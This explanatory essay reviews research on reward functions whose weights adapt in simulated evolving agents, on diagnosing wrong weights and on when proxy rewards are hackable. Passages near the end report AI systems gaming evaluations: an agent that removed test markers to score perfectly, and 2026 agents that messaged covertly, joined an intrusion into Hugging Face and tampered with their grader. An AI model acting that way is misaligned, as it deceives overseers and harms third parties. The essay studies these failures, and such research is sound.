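Even with the original weights, an Ent had reasons to leave some coins on the ground, since starving early reduced its reward by 1 and meant missing out on food and offspring. Bailey acknowledges that collecting fewer coins would have earned more total reward under those weights. The populations died out before they found such a policy, although they might have found one with many more attempts.

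The learner's settings probably made such a policy harder to find. The discount factor was 0.99 per step, with 50 steps per second, so a penalty of 1 ten seconds ahead counts for only 0.99^500, or about 0.007, while a coin within reach counts for 0.3. Avoiding death is therefore worth more than one coin only when death is less than about 2.4 seconds away.

A coin weight of 0.3 was fatal for this learner, but it might not be for a more far-sighted one. We would expect this from Singh and colleagues' framework, in which the best weights depend on the agent that learns from them. It would be worth repeating the experiment with fixed weights and a discount factor closer to 1. If that population survived, either changing the weights or making the learner more far-sighted could solve the problem.

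### What connects the rule to fitness

The six steps don't prevent the weight of a useless component from rising. As coins became more common, some family lines kept collecting more of them than expected, and their coin weights rose above 0.3 while those of other lines fell.

The average weight fell because Ents that collected many coins had fewer offspring. Suppose that out of 100 births, 40 are to mothers who collected more coins than expected and 60 to mothers who collected fewer. With a step of 0.01, the average weight changes by (40 × 0.01 − 60 × 0.01)/100 = −0.002. If the births had split evenly, the average would not have changed. Every birth counts once, and Bailey describes the process as a majority vote.

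The rule therefore cannot respond to a harm that leaves the number of births unchanged. If coins caused an illness that struck only after an Ent's last offspring was born, coin-rich and coin-poor mothers would have equal votes.

The rule can also respond to scarcity in the wrong direction. If plants became rare, most mothers would have eaten less than expected, and step 5 would lower the food weight just when food mattered most. Better-fed Ents would have more offspring, which would raise the weight again. We can't tell from Bailey's experiments which effect would be stronger, because the light that feeds the plants stayed constant.

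All Ents share one network, so an Ent with a high coin weight does not collect more coins because of it. The weight affects behaviour only through the pooled rewards that the network learns from. A bad weight therefore does an Ent no particular harm compared with its neighbours. Mothers and daughters probably have similar experiences mainly because a newborn appears beside its mother, at the same distance from the coins. If each Ent had its own network, natural selection could act on the weights directly, and RULE might perform quite differently.

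When Bailey switched on evolution, mutation changed the Ents' bodies but not their reward weights, so no population had weights that evolved through random mutation and selection. The results are good evidence that the weights had to be able to change, but much weaker evidence about whether a mother's comparison with her expectations works better than random mutation would.

Someone testing a single artificial agent has no births to count. Bailey suggests that an agent that does not reproduce could periodically replace itself with an updated version when it had gathered enough resources, comparing its recent reward with what it expected. This resource requirement would then have to serve the same function as unequal reproduction among the Ents. Without the requirement, the agent would raise the weight of whatever it had recently had more of.

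### When the Ents' bodies evolve too

Under the slower increase in coins, evolution and RULE together produced the largest populations in the study. The Ents' maximum mass fell from 25 kg to an average of 13.6 kg, and their maximum lifespan fell from 200 seconds to 118. They could reproduce at 23% of full size instead of 75%, and the energy reserve they aimed to keep nearly tripled. The population grew rapidly after about 14,000 seconds. It survived, and by the end it was collecting coins as fast as they fell.

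Under the faster increase, all 12 populations with both evolution and RULE died out, while 10 of 12 with RULE alone survived. Their average body had changed little by then, but their genes had become about 25% more varied. Bailey suggests that helpful mutations have small effects, while harmful ones can be serious in a population already under strain from coins, so losses begin before RULE has had time to lower the coin weight. This explanation fits the results for populations with fixed behaviour, which died out 1,100 to 1,250 seconds sooner with evolution than without it.

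An update rule that works on its own can therefore fail when another part of the agent changes at the same time. If a designer plans to retrain or modify an agent while its reward weights adjust, the test should include both changes at once.

### Vitamins and poisons

Collecting plain coins harms an Ent only when it could have been doing something more useful. To test the rule on coins with direct effects, Bailey made coins change an Ent's stored energy and its chance of becoming ready to reproduce. Helpful coins were "vitamins" and harmful ones were "poisons", each in two strengths.

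| Version | Change in energy | Chance of reproducing multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger vitamin | +10 | 5 |
| Weaker vitamin | +0.5 | 1.25 |
| Weaker poison | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stronger poison | −2 | 0.1 |

For comparison, a newborn starts with 1 unit of energy. The reward function has no component for stored energy, so a vitamin and a poison both earned the same reward of 0.3 at first. The difference could affect an Ent's reward only later, through food, offspring and pain.

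All twelve populations survived the faster increase, six with stronger vitamins and six with weaker ones. The coin weight rose to 1, the highest value allowed, in about 4,000 seconds with stronger vitamins and 8,000 with weaker ones. With weaker vitamins, the weight drifted below its starting value in some family lines before it rose, which makes sense if the benefit was only just large enough to influence the vote.

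The food weight fell at the same time, to 0.13 with stronger vitamins and 0.04 with weaker ones. The Ents had come to live largely on vitamins and ate much less food. A mother who eats less than expected gets less food reward than expected, so step 5 lowers the weight. Oddly, the weaker vitamins led to the lower food weight. The ranges from the individual runs do not overlap, so a single unusual run is unlikely to explain this.

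The poison results are less clear. In the study's main results table, 9 of 12 populations survived weaker poison under the slower increase. Their coin weight fell to 0.01, and the Ents almost stopped picking up poison and steered around it. None of the 12 populations facing stronger poison under the faster increase survived, and they lasted 4,988 seconds on average.

These two conditions differ in both strength and speed, so comparing them doesn't show which one killed the populations. Bailey nonetheless explains the difference by speed alone, as a race between the growing harm and the falling weight. The captions for the two sets of poison runs in the appendix describe both as weaker poison, one with the slower increase and one with the faster. If the captions are right, speed is the only difference and the explanation is reasonable, but the study has no results for stronger poison. If the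 table is right, nobody has separated the effects of strength and speed. An earlier version from 2024 adds to the confusion by calling the poison that the Ents abandoned "strong". Two more sets of runs, with weaker poison at the faster increase and stronger poison at the slower one, would separate the two causes if the labels were clear.

The food weight shows a smaller discrepancy. Bailey describes it as rising when coins were poisonous. It rose in the study's illustrated example run, but across the surviving populations it averaged 0.24 (range 0.17 to 0.42), below the starting value of 0.3.

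### Why the poison's weight did not become negative

The weight for poison could have fallen as low as −1, but it stopped just above zero. RULE makes a negative weight hard to keep. Suppose the coin weight is −0.1 and mothers of a certain age have usually picked up ten poisonous coins, so the expected total is −1. A mother who has picked up only five has a total of −0.5, which is higher than expected, so she passes on a higher weight. The mothers who are best at avoiding poison therefore push its weight back towards zero.

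If a population avoids the poison completely, all the totals are zero, so they carry no information about what the poison would do.

A weight near zero was low enough in this experiment because an Ent takes in poison only by choosing to pick it up. It might not be low enough if the poison lay among the food, because an indifferent Ent would swallow some while eating. The Ent would then need a clearly negative weight to make avoiding the poison worthwhile.

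### A resource the population has never met

The Ents in these tests had already learned to collect coins. In a final experiment, Bailey trained a new population in a world without coins, with a coin weight of only 0.001 and random expectations close to zero. Then either plain coins or vitamins began to fall, at the faster rate of increase.

With plain coins, the weight stayed near zero for the full 20,000 seconds. The Ents picked up a few coins by chance and mostly kept away from the area where the coins fell. With vitamins, the weight began to rise after 1,000 to 2,000 seconds and reached the maximum of 1 at about 15,000 seconds. The Ents spread out across the area where the vitamins fell and collected them quickly.

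The rule could therefore correct an undervalued component as well as an overvalued one, at least when the undervalued resource was common and clearly good. The correction took longer than in the earlier vitamin runs, where the weight began at 0.3 and reached 1 within 8,000 seconds. When the weight is near zero, few Ents try the new resource, so few mothers have anything to report about it.

The evidence here is weaker than for the coins, since Bailey describes only one run with each resource. The success criteria also required that Ents not learn to collect harmful amounts of a new poison, but no run introduced one. Plain coins are a weak substitute for a poison, because an Ent that tries a few loses almost nothing.

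The agent also started with an advantage because its reward function contained a component for coins, weighted close to zero, before any coins existed. Bailey calls this a dormant reward. RULE can adjust only the listed components, so an unlisted resource would never acquire a weight. Bailey proposes that an agent might add a component whenever something sufficiently surprising appeared, but leaves open how to build this.

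### If the vitamins disappeared

No experiment in the study took the vitamins away again, so this reasoning is untested. A population that had adapted to vitamins would have to go back to eating plants, with a food weight of 0.13 or 0.04. At 0.04, a unit of food would bring less reward than a unit of any other currency still at its starting weight of 0.1. The network would also have spent thousands of seconds learning to rely on vitamins, and newborns would still have only about ten seconds' worth of energy.

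The rule should at least push in the right direction. After generations of eating little, mothers would expect little reward from food, and any mother who ate well would exceed the expectation and pass on a higher weight. But climbing from 0.04 back to 0.3 would take at least 28 upward steps along a family line, and the population might not last that long. (How quickly weights can follow a changing world is a problem for every rule of this kind.)

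It would be more dangerous for the vitamins to lose their benefits but keep falling. The Ents would then have a coin weight of 1, more than three times the weight at which 50 coins per ten seconds proved fatal, and nearly 300 would be falling by the end of a run. This would be the closest test of a resource that stops helping, and the existing simulation could run it without new parts. An experimenter could separate the effects by comparing this population with one whose vitamins vanished and another whose coins had never been vitamins.

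### Could the Ents raise their own weights?

An agent whose behaviour influences its reward weights might learn to raise them so that it earns more reward for doing the same things. Bailey looked for this form of reward hacking in populations with RULE and evolution, while the coin supply stayed at ten. All the adjustable weights except the one for offspring had room to rise, but none showed a systematic increase. Bailey suggests that the need to survive may limit this hacking, since an Ent that spends more time on one rewarded activity has less for the others.

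A simpler explanation is that the Ents had almost no way of learning to hack their rewards through RULE. An Ent that collects extra coins raises its offspring's reward weight, so any benefit comes in another life, and the learning algorithm gives the Ent no credit for it. The network also cannot observe the weights. The result is therefore only weak evidence about other agents. An agent that adjusted its weights during its own life, and could foresee the adjustment, would be a much harder case.

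The Ents could exploit an error when it benefited them within their own lifetimes. Early in the project, a bug reversed the sign of velocity in the calculation of how much energy movement used. The Ents soon learned to race backwards in tight circles, gaining energy without eating.

Bailey is more cautious about the evolved populations that survived the slower increase and ended up collecting nearly all the coins. They had found a way to live with a great many coins and still gather the reward. Bailey calls this "reward co-operation" between evolution, learning and RULE, because the outcome was good for the population as well as for its reward. Bailey considers it an open question whether a more complex world would offer more opportunities for hacking.

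### Why the weights do not reveal a goal

Bailey argues that an auditor cannot tell from the final weights what a population needed in order to survive. In Bailey's hypothetical example, the food weight rises to 1 and all the others fall. The obvious conclusion would be that eating had become the key to survival, but heavy eating may have helped only because it starved out a second species that competed with the population for space. In that case the population needed space, and some other behaviour might have secured it just as well.

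The study's results support this argument. In the vitamin runs, the food weight was 0.04 even though energy still mattered, because the Ents were getting their energy from vitamins instead. The coin weight ended at 0.03 under the slower increase both with and without evolution, but the unevolved Ents left many coins on the ground, while the evolved population gathered them about as fast as they fell. An auditor who had only the two sets of weights could not have told these populations apart.

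## Finding why a wrong weight persists

An odd-looking weight doesn't prove that anything is wrong, because weights alone can't show what a population needs. The definition of an overvalued component suggests a direct test, which is to lower the weight in one of two copies of the agent, let both learn, and compare their fitness. If the copy with the lower weight does better, the weight was too high, and the next step is to find out why nothing corrected it.

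The right repair depends on why the wrong weight persists. A larger step size helps if the update rule is too slow, but if the rule uses a faulty measure of success, the agent will only reach the wrong weight sooner.

### The world changes faster than the weight

A rule can move a weight in the right direction in every generation and still leave the agent choosing badly for a while. Suppose an Ent can spend an hour gathering either food or useless coins. An hour yields 2 units of food at a weight of 0.3, so gathering food always earns 0.6. In generation n, an hour yields 1 + 0.5n coins, and the coin weight is 0.3 − 0.02n. Gathering coins then earns

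(1 + 0.5n) × (0.3 − 0.02n) = 0.3 + 0.13n − 0.01n²

This equals 0.6 in generations 3 and 10 and is higher in between, so the Ents wrongly prefer coins in generations 4 to 9.

The table shows what an hour of coins earns in this example and in two variations. In one variation the weight falls by 0.04 per generation, and in the other the supply grows by one coin per generation. No weight falls below zero.

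| Generation | Original example | Weight falls twice as fast | Supply grows twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.42 | 1.10 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 0.24 | 1.26 |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 12 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 13 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.56 |

When the weight falls twice as fast, coins never earn more than 0.45, and the Ents always choose food. When the supply grows twice as fast, coins earn more than food from generation 2 to generation 12, and more than twice as much at their peak.

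By generation 9 of the original example, the coin weight has dropped by 60%, yet the Ents are still choosing coins. An experimenter can test for lag by holding the world fixed while the update rule keeps running. If the supply stays at generation 6's level of four coins an hour, the Ents stop choosing coins in generation 8. If a weight is still wrong long after the world has stopped changing, something other than lag must explain it.

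The length of the delay depends on how the correction spreads. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare several ways in a mathematical model. Each individual takes one of two actions, and in any generation only one of the actions allows individuals to reproduce. If a whole family line takes the same action, it dies out the first time the other action succeeds. A line therefore grows fastest in the long run when the share of its members taking an action matches the probability that the action succeeds. If that probability is p and the share is f, the line's growth falls short of the best possible by

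R = p·ln(p/f) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

per generation. Lo and Zhao raise p from 0.4 to 0.6. A line that stays at the old share of 0.4 then has a shortfall of 0.081, which means it grows about 8% less per generation than a line at 0.6.

At the start, one individual in 10,000 has the new best behaviour. With natural selection alone, the population takes an average of 145 generations to remove 99% of its shortfall. If the other individuals can learn, and each generation passes on a behaviour one tenth closer to the best one, the average falls to 22 generations. It falls to about 6 if each generation also tries out a random improvement before it learns.

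With selection alone, the shortfall takes 125 of the 145 generations to fall to a tenth of its original size. For most of that time, the better-adapted line is spreading but is too rare to affect the average. An auditor who tracked only the population's average weight could easily conclude that nothing was correcting it, while a record of each family line's share would show the correction under way. By Lo and Zhao's formula, making the better line a hundred times rarer at the start adds roughly 57 generations. If no one has the better behaviour, selection alone can never produce it, because the model has no mutation.

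A slower learning rule can be better than a faster one. Giannakakis, Khajehabdollahi and Levina (2023), in *Environmental variability and network structure determine the optimal plasticity mechanisms*, used simulated evolution to set how fast agents learn. Their agents estimate the value of a food from its ingredients, whose values switch at random between two sets. After each estimate, the agent receives the food's true value with some noise added. The agents evolved to learn faster when the two sets differed more and slower when there was more noise. As the switches became more frequent, the evolved learning rate first rose quickly and then declined to zero. With very frequent switches, the agents did best by staying near the average of the two sets, which was never exactly right but avoided large errors.

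These agents adjust their estimates of food value, not their reward weights, but the same trade-off applies to a rule for adjusting weights. A weight that barely responds to the latest change may be a good compromise in a noisy world. To check whether it is, an auditor would have to measure fitness over many changes, because a test just after a single change will always favour the faster rule.

### Ecological traps

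Animals can get caught in a similar way when people alter their surroundings. An ecological trap is a habitat that animals prefer even though it lowers their fitness. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* distinguishes this from the broader term "evolutionary trap", which also covers other mistaken choices, such as the jewel beetle's attraction to beer bottles. Both push populations towards decline.

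Researchers have to measure preference and fitness separately to show that a habitat is a trap. Bruce Robertson and Richard Hutto did this in 2007 for the olive-sided flycatcher, a North American songbird that breeds in recently burned forest. Selective logging leaves an open forest that resembles a burned one. The birds preferred the logged forest, but their nests there succeeded about half as often as in burned forest.

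Lag is a reasonable explanation, since open forest was a good sign of a nesting site for far longer than people have been logging. But measurements of preference and nesting success can't show how the preference arose or whether it is now weakening. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* points out that some animals avoid traps because they respond well to new circumstances at once. Others escape by changing their behaviour during their lives. So an artificial agent's outdated weight may do little harm if the agent has another way of learning to avoid the resource.

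### The error costs too little

Selection can also leave a wrong weight in place when correcting it would hardly change the number of offspring. Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, simulated a population that evolves without an explicit fitness score. Agents use energy to live and move, and gain it by eating. An agent with more energy is less likely to die and more likely to have a child. The child inherits its parent's reward weights with small random changes, and these weights stay fixed for life. It inherits no behaviour, so it has to use its reward function to learn how to feed itself.

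The weights started near zero. After about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, food weights were positive in nearly all agents in all five runs. Most were above 4, on a scale from −10 to 10.

Kanagawa and Doya then added poisonous food, which the agents could tell apart from normal food. The weight for normal food again became strongly positive and stayed there. The weight for poison also ended up positive in most runs, although eating poison reduced an agent's energy. The paper gives this loss as 0.4 units in its description of the environment but 0.6 in its results, so the actual figure is unclear. A normal item supplied 1 unit.

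The population could survive eating poison because an agent that ate everything would still gain energy on average. The world held up to 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones. If an agent met them in those proportions and ate them all, it would gain an average of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.65 units per item, or 0.60 if each poisonous item took away 0.6 units instead of 0.4. An agent that skipped the poison would gain 0.75. Eating everything wastes 13% to 20% of the available energy, whereas an agent that avoided normal food would starve.

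Kanagawa and Doya conclude that the main reward, for normal food, leads the evolution of the reward function, while less important weights can drift in many directions. Their experiment with poor food supports this. Eating poor food benefited agents by supplying 0.2 units of energy, but its weight ended up anywhere from clearly negative to positive. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a negative weight may help agents concentrate on better food.

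Weak selection may not fully explain the poison result. Losing 13% to 20% of the available energy is a substantial loss, and if the weight had drifted, we would expect it to be negative in about half the runs. With so few runs, a majority of positive weights could still be a coincidence, since five coin tosses produce at least four heads 19% of the time. The positive weight may also have been useful early in life. Kanagawa and Doya suggest this for movement, which uses energy but acquired a strongly positive weight in two of the five original runs. A reward for moving gives newborns something to learn from before they have found any food, and a reward for touching poison might do the same.

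Selection is weaker when food is plentiful. In a smaller world with the same supply of food, agents lived 19 times as long on average, and the food weight rose only slightly above zero. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that too much food can stop evolution. But their runs all lasted about the same number of steps, so the longer-lived agents went through fewer generations, and part of the difference in food weight could be lag.

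Repeated runs are the best way to recognise weak selection, because weights that matter for survival end up with similar values in every run, while the others scatter. A large weight doesn't by itself indicate strong selection, because mutations in this simulation occasionally cause big jumps. When Kanagawa and Doya let the weights mutate without selection, the weights eventually spread to the limits of the scale. An auditor can run the same comparison to check whether selection affected a weight's final value.

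Population size roughly limits how small an error selection can correct. As a rule of thumb in population genetics, chance outweighs selection when an error reduces the number of offspring by less than about one divided by the population size. Kanagawa and Doya's populations had around 140 members, so an error that reduced the number of offspring by less than about 0.7% could persist indefinitely.

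Making the environment more demanding can reveal an error that matters little in an easy one. When Kanagawa and Doya moved the food supply to a different corner after every thousand items eaten, the movement weight became mostly negative in all five runs. Agents lived about as long as before, so moving the food had not simply made survival harder. Kanagawa and Doya argue that it made learning, and with it an energy-efficient reward function, more important.

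### Other behaviour makes up for the error

A wrong weight may do little damage because another part of the agent compensates for it. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya expected prey to evolve a negative weight for being near predators, which would act as fear. In two of the five main runs, most prey instead evolved a positive weight for being near predators and a strongly positive weight for being near other prey. Their explanation is that living in groups protected the prey enough to make individual fear less necessary.

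In a third run, the prey split into two family groups after about five million steps. In one, most prey had positive weights for predators and lived in larger groups. In the other, prey were more often alone and turned away more sharply when a predator came close. The two coexisted for millions of steps, but the more fearful family group became the larger one between eight and nine million steps. Living in larger groups apparently helped prey enough to sustain the positive weight for a long time, but not enough to outcompete the other family group in that run.

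This evidence is correlational, since nobody prevented the prey from grouping. An experimenter could prevent this by placing prey with positive predator weights in the world one at a time. If grouping protects them, these prey should die sooner than solitary prey with negative weights. In general, a behaviour compensates for a wrong weight if the weight does little harm until someone removes that behaviour.

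Some weights that look wrong may be useful. When Kanagawa and Doya gave predators larger mouths, which made hunting easier, the predators' weight for eating became negative in most runs. In another run with large mouths, the predators had high weights for eating and for being near prey just before the prey population crashed, and the predators then died out. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a negative weight may keep predators from eating too many prey.

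Harmful things can also come with a benefit. In a world without predators, Kanagawa and Doya added pitfalls that took 10 units of energy from an agent per collision, the energy in ten items of food. They expected agents to fear the pitfalls, but the weight for being near them became positive in all five runs they reported. Food tended to collect around the pitfalls, so agents that went there could eat well. Many died close to the pitfalls, but some survived three or four collisions.

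Kanagawa and Doya suspect that the food explains the positive weight. They also point out that pitfalls don't hunt, don't multiply, and often don't kill, which would weaken selection against approaching them. Moving the food away from the pitfalls would distinguish these explanations. If the weight then turned negative, the auditor would know that the positive weight had been guiding agents to food.

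In foraging experiments by Giannakakis and colleagues, some agents had a second network that turned the estimated value of the nearest food into movement. Many of these agents scored nourishing food as bad and poison as good. They foraged exactly as well as the others because the movement network had evolved to compensate by approaching food with negative scores.

The researchers then limited the estimate to a yes or no, which gave the movement network less information to reinterpret. Performance stayed the same, but the learned values varied less between agents and matched the true food values more closely. Anyone interpreting an agent's weights should therefore check how much the rest of the agent can reinterpret them. Correcting such a weight in isolation is also risky, because an agent whose backwards estimates were flipped to their true signs would start eating poison.

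Ackley and Littman found a related effect, which they called shielding, in their 1991 simulations. Their agents inherited a network that evaluated their situation and a set of starting behaviours, which learning then modified. An agent born with good behaviour could do well even if its evaluations were faulty, so selection had little chance to remove the faults. This protection can wear off during a long life, because the faulty evaluations gradually train the good behaviour away.

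Ackley and Littman kept one successful population running long past the planned end of their experiment, and it eventually died out. We can't tell from one extinction whether shielded faults caused it, but it is a good reason to test agents for longer than it takes them to look well adapted. An auditor can look for shielding by training a new agent, which starts with random behaviour, on the same reward function. If the new agent does much worse than the old one after plenty of training, the inherited behaviour was probably hiding a fault.

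### The agent lacks the relevant experience

An agent that dies from a mistake cannot learn from it. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* gives this as the reason fear of predators has to be innate. A prey animal that approaches a predator and escapes may learn something, but if it is eaten, no animal learns from its death. The death changes later behaviour only through selection, because the dead animal leaves fewer copies of its weights.

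Data that omit deaths can mislead researchers as well. In the same study, so many populations went extinct with the richest food supply that the results cover only 5 of the 13 runs. Most prey in those five had a positive weight for predators. The prey in the other eight may have had different weights, so it is hard to tell whether plentiful food encourages the positive weight or populations with that weight were just more likely to last. An auditor should keep the records of agents and populations that failed and compare their weights with the survivors'.

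Avoidance can hide information too. An agent that stops sampling after bad experiences never gathers the evidence that would change its estimate, whereas good experiences lead to more sampling, which corrects an estimate that was too high. The organisational researchers Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in 2001, after Mark Twain's observation that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will avoid cold ones as well.

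Suppose an agent finds a new kind of berry. Eating one is worth 1 three times out of four and −1 otherwise, an average of 0.5. The agent starts with an estimated value V of zero and updates it after each berry by the rule V ← V + 0.2 × (r − V), where r is what that berry was worth. It stops eating the berries if V becomes negative.

- If the first berry is bad, V falls to −0.2 and the agent never eats another. The probability of this is 25%.
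- If the first is good and the second is bad, V rises to 0.2 and then falls to −0.04, so the agent also stops. The probability of this is about 19%.

After eating at most two berries, 44% of agents have permanently given up on a food that would have been good for them. Even if the berries were never bad again, these agents would not find out.

The berry's reward is accurate in this example, and the agent goes wrong only because it stops collecting data. A rule that adjusts reward weights can fail in the same way, because agents rarely use a resource with a low weight. This is probably why the Ents in Bailey's study were slower to adopt vitamins when the vitamin weight started near zero.

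An auditor can easily check for this cause by counting how often each component has occurred recently. If a component has hardly occurred, its weight reflects old experience or its starting value. The auditor can then supply the missing experience, for example by giving some agents the resource whether or not they seek it, and compare their fitness with that of the others. Doing this in a simulation or with expendable copies avoids harm if the resource turns out to be dangerous.

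### The feedback is wrong

An update rule can be fast, have plenty of data and be under strong pressure to improve, yet still settle on the wrong weight because its measure of success is faulty. One way a measure can be faulty is by rewarding a means as though it were an end.

Lo and Zhao extend their model to cover this case. They consider agents that direct their own adaptation. In each generation, an agent generates several variants of its behaviour, keeps the one that an evaluator rates best, and then learns from there. Suppose the best behaviour is to take an action 60% of the time, but the evaluator's target is 70%. The agent approaches 70% at exactly the same rate at which it would have approached a correct target. Trying more variants gets it there sooner. Its growth shortfall never disappears and levels off at

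0.6 × ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

per generation.

Natural selection can still correct the population, because births depend on what actually happens and not on the evaluator's rating. If some family line already takes the action 60% of the time, it will eventually outgrow the mistaken line. A smaller error in the evaluator does less harm per generation but takes much longer to correct. With a target of 70%, a correct line that starts as one individual in 10,000 needs about 400 generations to make up half the population, counting from when the mistaken line has settled. With a target of 61%, the shortfall is only about 0.0002, and the same takeover needs around 44,000 generations.

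A single artificial agent has no competing lines, so selection can't correct a wrong weight, and its developers have to supply an independent check. The sign of a faulty measure is a score that keeps improving while separate measurements of the true objective level off or get worse. Lo and Zhao give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of AI agents that rewrite their own code. One agent earned a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test used to detect it, so the score alone would have suggested that the problem was solved.

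### The feedback is unrepresentative

Feedback can mislead even when it is accurate in every case it covers. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) study agents that choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct when the two conflict. They compare several ways to choose. One is a fixed weighted sum of the two objectives, which the agent converts into a probability of choosing the task. Another learns by counting how often each objective has earned a reward in each kind of situation.

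The fixed weights work badly when the stakes change. Suppose an agent must break a rule to do a task, the penalty for breaking it is 3, and the task weight is 0.5. The agent does the task with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = 0.5 × (task value) − 3. It then breaks the rule 12% of the time for a task worth 2 and 88% of the time for a task worth 10, even if people never want the rule broken. If the tests included only low-value tasks, the weights would look acceptable.

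The learned policy adapts to whatever its environment rewards. With enough experience of human judgements, it converges on the trade-offs that people reward, a process Brennan and colleagues call socialization. Later training can undo socialization in the same way. If the agent trains in a sandbox, an isolated environment that rewards only task completion, every episode moves it closer to always choosing the task.

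If an agent chooses in proportion to its reward counts, and people have rewarded conduct 90 times and the task 10 times in one kind of situation, it chooses the task 10% of the time there. After k sandbox episodes of the same kind, each adding one to the task count, that probability is (10 + k)/(100 + k), which reaches 50% after 80 episodes. With ten times as much human experience in the same proportions, it would take 800 episodes. Brennan and colleagues prove that, for learners that keep all their experience, deeper socialization takes proportionally longer to reverse.

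They also warn that violations can appear well before the agent's usual preference changes. In the example with 100 human judgements, the chance of breaking the rule doubles to 20% after 13 sandbox episodes. An auditor who checked only which action the agent usually preferred would see no difference until much later.

Limited memory makes the agent more vulnerable. If it keeps only its last 50 experiences, with the human judgements in the same proportions, it prefers the task after 23 sandbox episodes. After 50, no human judgements remain in its memory, however many there were originally. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks. The results suggest that the training target and the retention of experience both matter, but the researchers don't claim that deployed language models work the same way.

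Their motivating case shows how hard the diagnosis can be. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tasks in isolated environments. The agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them later took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that the agents directed much of their activity at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. It also found cases of refusal and restraint. Task-only rewards in training could produce behaviour like this, but so could a faulty grader or a goal the agents learned despite a good reward. Brennan and colleagues accept that the observations don't establish how the agents acquired their behaviour.

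To test for unrepresentative feedback, an auditor needs a record of what the agent trained on and in what order. The auditor can compare how often each kind of situation appeared in recent training with how often it appears in use, especially situations where the objectives conflict. If these conflicts are missing from the record, the auditor can add them to a copy of the agent's training in realistic proportions, without changing the update rule. If the weight then recovers, the selection of experiences caused the error, but if it stays wrong, that suggests a fault in the feedback itself or in the rule.

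## Estimating how much harm a wrong weight will do

After finding a wrong weight, an auditor must decide how urgently to fix it. Some errors in a weight do no harm, but a slightly larger error in the same weight can leave an agent with a third less than it could have had.

Suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between foraging and collecting worthless coins. Foraging for h hours produces a true value of √h, so each extra hour adds less than the one before. The proxy reward counts foraging correctly but adds a for every hour spent on coins:

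proxy reward = √h + a × (10 − h)

After h hours of foraging, continuing adds true value at a rate of 1/(2√h) per hour and gives up coin reward at a rate of a per hour. An agent that maximises the proxy reward forages until the two rates are equal, at h = 1/(4a²), or for all ten hours if that is more than ten.

| Coin reward per hour (a) | Hours spent foraging | Proxy reward | True value | True value lost |
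|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0% |
| 0.158 | 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 6.25 | 3.25 | 2.5 | 21% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 68% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 10.25 | 0.5 | 84% |

The threshold of 0.158 is 1/(2√10), the rate at which foraging still adds value at the end of the tenth hour. Below it, the agent never gives up foraging time for coins. At a weight of 0.1, coins aren't overvalued by the definition used here, because lowering the weight would gain the agent nothing. Above the threshold, the share of true value lost at coin weight a is 1 − 0.158/a, which rises fastest just above the threshold. Raising the weight from 0.158 to 0.25 adds 37 percentage points to the loss, but the same increase from 0.5 adds only about 5.

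An auditor has to compare the coin weight with the value of the last hour of foraging, because the agent gives up that hour first. Ten hours of foraging average 0.316 per hour, so comparing with the average would make a coin weight of 0.25 look safe when it isn't.

The threshold also falls as the agent gets more time. With 40 hours it is 0.079, so a coin weight of 0.1, which was harmless before, leads the agent to forage for 25 hours and lose 21% of the achievable true value. A weight that passes tests on an agent with limited time can therefore become harmful when the agent has more time.

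### When a proxy can never mislead

The safest proxy would be one that an agent could optimise as hard as it liked without ever doing worse by the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such proxies exist. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

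J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that switching from one policy to the other raises one reward and lowers the other. If no two policies do this, the pair is unhackable. Ties are allowed.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each truly worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans each room or leaves it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth half as much. A proxy that rewards all three rooms but weights them wrongly can also be either hackable or unhackable. If the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that weights them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen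 alone.

These cases are no longer safe once the robot can act at random. For example, under the proxy that omits the kitchen, a robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 by both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 by the proxy but 1 by the true reward, so the proxy ranks the two robots in the wrong order.

Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises the total of one while lowering the total of the other. Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds only if the two functions rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same total. Their result covers all policies, including random ones, in any environment with finitely many states and actions and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action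 in each state, and a policy that acts partly at random can shift those frequencies slightly in any direction the environment permits. Unless one weighted sum is constant or both increase in exactly the same direction, some small shift raises one and lowers the other.

If only a finite set of policies is considered, every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't guarantee such a proxy.

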